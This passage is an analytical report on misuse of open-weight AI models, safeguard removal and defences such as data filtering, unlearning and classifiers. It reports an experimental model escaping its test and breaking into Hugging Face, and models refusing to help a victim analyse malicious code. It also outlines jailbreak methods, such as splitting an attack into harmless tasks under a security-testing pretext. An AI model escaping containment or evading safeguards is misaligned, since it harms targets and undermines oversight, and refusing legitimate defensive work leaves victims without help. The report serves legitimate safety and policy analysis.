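| Mouton and colleagues (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* | Teams planned a biological attack on paper | Internet alone, or internet and a language model | No significant difference in how workable experts judged the plans |
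| Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* | 50 experts and 50 students answered questions on the stages of making a threat | Internet alone, or internet and GPT-4 | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices solved biology problems on a computer | Internet alone, or with language models | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
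| Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices did laboratory work resembling steps in making a virus | Internet alone, or with language models | 5.2% completed the main tasks with models, 6.6% without |

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Their result is therefore evidence about $H_u - H_0$ for a 2023 model, and it suggests that the difference was small. But each cohort had only 50 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

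The two trials from 2026 seem to disagree. In the computer-based study, models helped novices a great deal, and novices with models outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about the models' safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they wanted. The participants had not altered any weights. They were mostly asking about biology problems without announcing a plan to hurt anyone, so there was less reason for the models to refuse.

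The models made no significant difference in the laboratory. About four of the 77 people with models completed the work, as did about five of the 76 without. Because almost everyone in both groups failed, the trial had little chance of detecting anything short of a very large effect on completion. The results for separate tasks were more favourable to the models. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical one by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62.

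The most likely explanation for the difference is that a novice in a laboratory needs manual skill as well as knowledge, and a model that can't see a contaminated dish may not help much with that skill. Kapoor and colleagues had already suggested, based on earlier research, that access to information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack. If so, refusing to give the information prevents less harm than one would expect from written tests.

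The finding may not hold for newer models, which could be better at guiding practical work than the mid-2025 models Hong and colleagues tested. Such trials take months to run, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 improved substantially from one release to the next. Trial participants also have a fixed amount of time and no intention of hurting anyone, while a real attacker might spend years on the task or recruit a trained biologist.

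### The supply of modified copies

People who want a model that doesn't refuse requests usually don't have to alter one themselves. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still available in November.

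This is strong evidence that altered models are easy to find, but weaker evidence of how many people misuse them, because it counts uploads rather than users. Uploaders choose the labels themselves, and one altered model can appear many times in different compressed versions. Some uploads will be copies of small, old models that could do little harm. The figure also leaves out altered models that lack such a label or are on other sites.

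Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not clearly break this rule, because the altered model may have no particular purpose. In early October the platform took down one model whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but it left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The same uploader still offered other unrestricted models and advertised one as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests. The makers of another model promoted it with the claim that they had tested it by generating working ransomware.

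Critics of the platform mainly worry about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving unrestricted copies to everyone. The distinction matters most for casual misusers, who could download an altered copy but wouldn't make one. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, so it has an interest in the issue.

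Defenders of altered models argue that removing refusals doesn't determine how people will use the model. The developer of one removal tool, who regards safety training as censorship, said that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". The developer also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Woodward accepts that unrestricted models are useful to professionals who investigate security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

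Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for something between a model its developer fully controls and one with nearly every restriction removed.

Open-weight models have also been used for defence. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from one of the company's own cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the platform first tried to investigate with commercial US models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. In this case, refusals hindered the victim of an attack by a closed model.

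### Services sold to criminals

Some criminals pay for a ready-made service rather than download a model. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The team examined 212 services and chatbots that offered help with tasks such as writing malware and phishing emails, and identified eight underlying models. Some sellers used open-weight models with few or no restrictions, while others used a closed model through its developer's interface and added a jailbreak. The team recovered 182 prompts that sellers had used to bypass the safeguards of public LLM services.

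At least one seller profited from this market, taking in more than $28,000 in two months. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that buyers committed more crimes, or succeeded at them more often, than they would have otherwise. Buyers can also be disappointed, because sellers of illegal products have little reason to describe them honestly.

In 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots that sellers had advertised on a criminal forum. Its researchers had extracted the hidden instructions of both. One chatbot ran on Mixtral and the other on Grok, a closed model accessed through its developer's interface and instructed to ignore its usual restrictions.

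Mixtral had few refusals to remove, so the case shows that criminals use open-weight models but gives little evidence about whether removing refusals leads to crime. The Grok service, which did much the same thing for buyers, shows that a seller could also use a closed model, at least until the developer noticed.

### Attacks with closed and open models

The most detailed accounts of misuse concern closed models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to governments. The groups had used its models for research, translation, debugging code and drafting phishing material. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what they could already get from public non-AI tools.

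By 2025 attackers were using closed models for much more of their work. Anthropic's threat report that August described a criminal who used Claude's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese government. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign.

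The second group overcame Claude's safety training without changing any weights. It split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. This resembles the false explanation that often got past GLM-5.3's refusals in Anthropic's tests. The same approach failed against the Claude models that Anthropic tested in 2026, possibly because the models had improved since the espionage campaign or because a simulated test differs from an attack by a patient, well-funded group.

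Misuse of closed models may extend beyond hacking. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a September 2026 revelation that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons.

There are fewer well-documented attacks with open-weight models, but some exist. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that Russian military hackers had attacked Ukraine with malware that queried an open-weight Qwen model for commands as it ran. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online interface and requested commands for routine tasks, such as gathering information about the computer and copying documents. Such requests needn't look suspicious, so the attackers may not have needed to remove the model's refusals.

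Evidence from recorded attacks is limited because a report that an attacker used an open-weight model does not by itself show that weak safety training made the attack possible. An investigator would also need to know whether the attacker used an altered copy, whether the original model would have refused, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

### What investigators can see

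A closed service keeps records that a downloaded model doesn't, so the larger number of detailed reports about closed models doesn't mean that criminals prefer them. Anthropic, for example, screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues distinguish several ways of running an open-weight model, and investigators have different evidence available in each.

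| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | The developer | Account details, payments and patterns across many requests |
| Open-weight model on a service that hosts models | The hosting company, if it keeps logs | Account details and payments |
| Open-weight model on a rented cloud computer | Usually only the user | Billing records and the amount of computing used |
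| Open-weight model on a private machine | Only the user | Traces left at the victim's end, or a seized computer |

The Qwen malware belongs in the second row. It contacted an online service, which left evidence of which model it used. If the hackers had run the same model on their own server, investigators might have found the resulting commands on the victim's computer without knowing what had written them. The two criminal chatbots could be found because their sellers had to advertise.

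Records from closed services have gaps too. Developers decide what to publish, and reporting misuse also shows customers and governments that they can catch offenders. Some misuse will look like legitimate work and go unnoticed. But a company can search its logs when it learns of a new method of misuse, which Z.ai and Meta can't do for copies of their models on other people's machines.

The lack of records isn't evidence that open-weight misuse is common, either. Criminals have practical reasons to use closed models, which are usually more capable and need no special hardware. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum memory for running that model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. A criminal could rent that much, but using a stolen account on a closed service may be simpler.

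### The dispute after GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was the first real test of what happens when anyone can download a model with advanced hacking abilities. Its weights became public on 28 August 2026. In September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that its weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". If that increase quickly led to harm, attacks should have followed.

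Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that there was little public evidence that anything had changed since GLM-5.3's release more than a month earlier. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his case. Lambert said that GLM-5.3 had, by every measure, reached the level of ability that people associated with Claude Mythos Preview. He inferred that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights, the world would probably have coped, with more incidents but no sudden catastrophe. He added that public information linked most AI-assisted attacks to closed models, and he thought all this weakened the case for banning open weights.

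Lambert qualified his argument, saying that he had much to learn about how cybersecurity works in practice and that the true answer would take years to emerge.

One reply is that detection lags behind attacks. Blanco notes that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model. Lambert's article appeared only 39 days after the release. In that time, an attacker would have had to obtain and run the model, find a target and break in. The victim would then have had to notice the attack, and an investigator would have had to identify the model and say so publicly.

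A hypothetical calculation shows how little silence might mean. Suppose that each serious attack with GLM-5.3 had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model within those 39 days. The chance that ten such attacks would all go unattributed is:

$$(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So even after ten serious attacks, there would more likely than not be no public case. With 100 attacks, the chance of no public case falls to 0.6%. These estimates depend on the 5% figure, which is a guess, but they suggest that the absence of reports is better evidence against a large wave of attacks than against a few. An attack that shut down a hospital system or a power grid would also be visible at once, even if nobody could tell which model the attackers had used. Lambert's observation therefore counts most strongly against predictions of rapid, widespread disruption.

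Events later in October made Lambert reconsider. In a podcast on 25 October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, he and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October", including serious flaws affecting the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab. He wrote that the month had come to mark the point when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

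A disclosure reports a flaw that defenders can then repair, and doesn't by itself show that anyone has broken in. Lambert cited reports that emergency responders were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working. He also mentioned a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warned that crypto companies are a poor indicator of new harm because they have a long history of thefts. Neither the disclosures nor the Binance incident is evidence about GLM-5.3 unless investigators can connect the model to them.

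Mowshowitz (2026) gave a similar account of the damage so far in *AI #192*, a newsletter published the day before Lambert's second article. Most of the important recent hacks had done no major damage because security testers and well-meaning researchers had carried them out. Mowshowitz expected this to change and thought the world was on "borrowed time". There was already at least one exception, in which hackers demanded a large ransom from the company GMO, which refused to pay.

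Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, is harder to place on either side. Even before GLM-5.3, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open-weight models were the more urgent danger, because attackers could use them to look for unknown flaws without anyone watching, or retrain them to run long romance and investment scams with little supervision. Yet in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he also discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, and why the cyber catastrophe that experts have predicted since the early 2000s never arrived. These positions are compatible, since private use of an unrestricted model could be a serious danger even if defenders have gained more from AI so far.

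Saxe also expects governments to retrain open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons. The original model's refusals would hardly matter then, because retraining for hacking would probably remove them. Refusals matter more for the many less skilled scammers and minor criminals, whose misuse is also the least likely to prompt an investigation into which model they used.

Clear predictions would help settle the dispute, since a month without attacks is consistent with both sides' views. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI might happen. It also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Distributors would include platforms that host altered models.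 A download record on one of these platforms may be the only trace an attacker leaves before the attack.

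## Protections beyond refusal training

Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 removing the refusals of Llama-2-70B-chat, and Anthropic spent $4,400 removing those of GLM-5.3. Developers have other ways to limit misuse besides refusal training. They can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, try to erase it after training, put filters around the model, or control who gets the weights and when. For an open-weight model, how useful each of these is depends on whether it still works once other people have the weights.

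### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Refusal training leaves the knowledge needed for harmful answers in the weights, and a little retraining can make it usable again. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder that is by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological weapons removed.

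The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. The rest went through a small classifier, which selected the ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

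The word list alone flagged 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training. The classifier cleared nearly half of these, so only 4.96% were removed. The team also trained a model on data filtered by the word list alone, accepting the loss of many harmless documents in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models never saw the options side by side, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

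The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, whereas outside testers had estimated that the best defences added after pretraining lasted several hundred. Training on harmless encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. This fits the suppressed-capability account of refusals, under which retraining works quickly because it uncovers something the model already knows, since the filtered models had little such knowledge to uncover.

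An attack can be cheap even when a model resists 10,000 steps. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost around $200 according to the Effective Altruism Forum post on tamper resistance. It may be harder for an attacker to collect hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text, which the researchers already had. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

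#### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may be able to use the prompt to give a filtered model the information it lacks, without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Someone running the model at home could paste in papers or connect it to a search tool.

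Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could read it without a model, so the model may add little. But human experts find answers online more effectively than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of models. If so, a model that knows no virology would be a worse research assistant than one that does, even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

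The provider of a closed model could make use of the same weakness by training the model without the dangerous material and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

#### Where filtering works less well

The experiment used fairly small models and tested only whether they could answer questions. Other results are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity, and one version was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. They don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

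Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

Filtering also does little to prevent fraud or harassment. A scammer mainly needs a model that writes persuasively, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the product.

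### Erasing knowledge after training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, and a developer can use it after discovering that a model contains unwanted knowledge. However, it is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed the knowledge or only kept it from appearing in the model's outputs.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with one of the strongest methods of this kind, circuit breaking. It trains small additions to the weights that keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text but make it as unrelated as possible to the original activity on dangerous text. This is meant to stop the model from processing the dangerous subject properly. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice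 questions, but the two methods failed under different attacks.

| Attack | Filtered pretraining | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmless encyclopaedia text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Retraining on relevant biology | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Retraining and putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

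The first row is strong evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, since encyclopaedia articles are very unlikely to have retaught the model virology. Using both methods together protected better against several attacks, including answers supplied in the prompt. But no combination withstood the attack in the last row, and someone with the weights can easily carry out both parts of it.

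Other unlearning methods have done no better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading methods. Casper and colleagues found that outside testers had consistently undone unlearning within dozens of training steps. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make these effects last longer, but it has usually reduced the model's abilities too much.

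O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the results to the last phase of training. This slowed later retraining only slightly and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

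A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model during pretraining and leave those parts out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

### Filters around the model

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks the chat model's inputs or outputs. An input classifier checks the user's request and can stop it from reaching the model. An output classifier checks the answer and can withhold it, which helps when a disguised request looks harmless but the answer doesn't. CAISI's tests with the filters switched off suggest that classifiers provide much of the protection in the strongest closed models, at least against hacking requests.

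Developers of open-weight models can publish filters too. Meta offers Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe, which anyone can run alongside a chat model. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released similar tools. A business that serves the public has good reasons to use a filter, but anyone who downloads a chat model's weights can run the model without one. This takes no retraining and no skill beyond that needed to run the model.

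Tse and colleagues still recommend these tools because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled users and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems. Filters therefore work best on ordinary users and casual misusers of a hosted model, and don't stop someone who runs the weights privately and wants the harmful answer.

#### The cost of false alarms

Even a good filter can block mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the others, then the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is:

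$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 requests to a service is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful. With numbers like these, a developer has to choose between annoying many legitimate users and letting more misuse through.

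#### How Fable 5's filters failed and changed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests a "safety margin". The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that this would annoy more users. In a separate post on the safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

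| Group | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

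The second group includes work that many security professionals do every day, so the filters by design exclude some people who would use the model for defence.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

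Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although other researchers could check it by running the same tests. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

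Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence about unreported methods. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. When a filter blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a false alarm does less harm.

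Anthropic could not do any of this for a model people had already downloaded. But central control also meant that every Fable 5 customer lost the model because of a flaw most of them had nothing to do with.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily attackers can turn them into an attack, and how easily attackers can find them. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. In one example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, but would add nothing now that every scanner detects the flaw.

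This is the idea of marginal risk applied to jailbreaks. Each capable open-weight release improves the tools available to attackers, so a filter that stops a closed model from doing what GLM-5.3 can do prevents less harm now that GLM-5.3 has been released.

### Testing the model an attacker could make

Only the protections built into the weights stay with a downloaded copy, and attackers can weaken most of them. The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent a dangerous model from spreading. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make no specific policy recommendations, but they say that developers shouldn't release open weights without testing for risks, including the risks if someone retrains the model and removes its protections.

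Few developers had reported using such protections. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a tampered model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders could not check.

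Tse and colleagues go further and propose rules for release. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and for Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so one of the companies whose releases the rules would restrict helped to write them. They argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model, with its filters and monitoring, might therefore be too dangerous to publish. They sort releases into three zones:

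- In the green zone, the risk remains acceptable even if someone modifies the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

The developer should also repeat the tests after any major change to training. That would have mattered for GLM-5.3, which gained much of its hacking ability through further fine-tuning of an already public model. Like Bengio and colleagues, Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

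Placing a model in a zone depends on judgement. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider who might attack, what the model can do, where people will use it and how well society could cope, but they give no formula for combining these factors. Two developers could follow the framework honestly and put the same model in different zones.

### What would be lost by keeping weights closed

The case for publishing weights is partly about safety. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal activity, and many of the experiments on refusals would have been impossible without them. TamperBench could test 21 models because their developers had published the weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims by examining the model itself, which they can't do fully through a chat service.

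Open weights give users more control over their data and tools. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. A developer can adapt one to a minority language that large companies neglect, or use it where there is no reliable internet connection. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so without open weights many countries and smaller organisations would have little part in shaping the technology. They say these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

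Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, when safeguards on US models hindered its investigation of the break-in by an OpenAI model. A security team that depends on a closed service can lose access when it most needs it, because of a false alarm or a suspension like Fable 5's.

The size of these benefits is uncertain. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) support openness where developers can show it is safe, but they found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to infer them from open-source software. They also object to treating all open-weight models alike, since some popular ones are about 400 times larger than others. A strict rule designed for GLM-5.3 would do needless harm if applied to a small translation model.

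### Staged access and the two-week delay

Developers can keep some of these benefits by widening access in steps. They might start with vetted researchers, then offer the model through a hosted service, and publish the weights only if they find no serious problem. This lets them watch how people use the model while they can still change their plans. But vetted access doesn't give a hospital or an independent researcher the same freedom as a downloaded copy.

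Technical compromises exist, though none is ready for the largest models. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays with the developer. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues also say researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Developers could instead encrypt the model so that it works only with inputs they have approved, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

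Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' models that are most skilled at hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once it released the weights, and altered copies appeared within days.

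The delay could still have done some lasting good. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and a flaw that a maintainer fixes before the release stays fixed whatever anyone later does to the model. But two weeks is a short time for maintainers to write fixes and users to install them. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access, but it would be a better one if there were evidence that the tests could have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

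One developer's caution also does little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues identified this problem a year before GLM-5.3 was released. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but by the end of August anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at writing exploits.

Some protections don't depend on what a model refuses or who holds its weights. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, who drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities, call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a published model. But they also say that society can't rely on prevention alone once weights are public. They want faster repair of software flaws, especially in critical infrastructure, and wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person with dangerous instructions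 would still struggle to get the materials. However, they found little research on how well most such measures work against misuse of AI.
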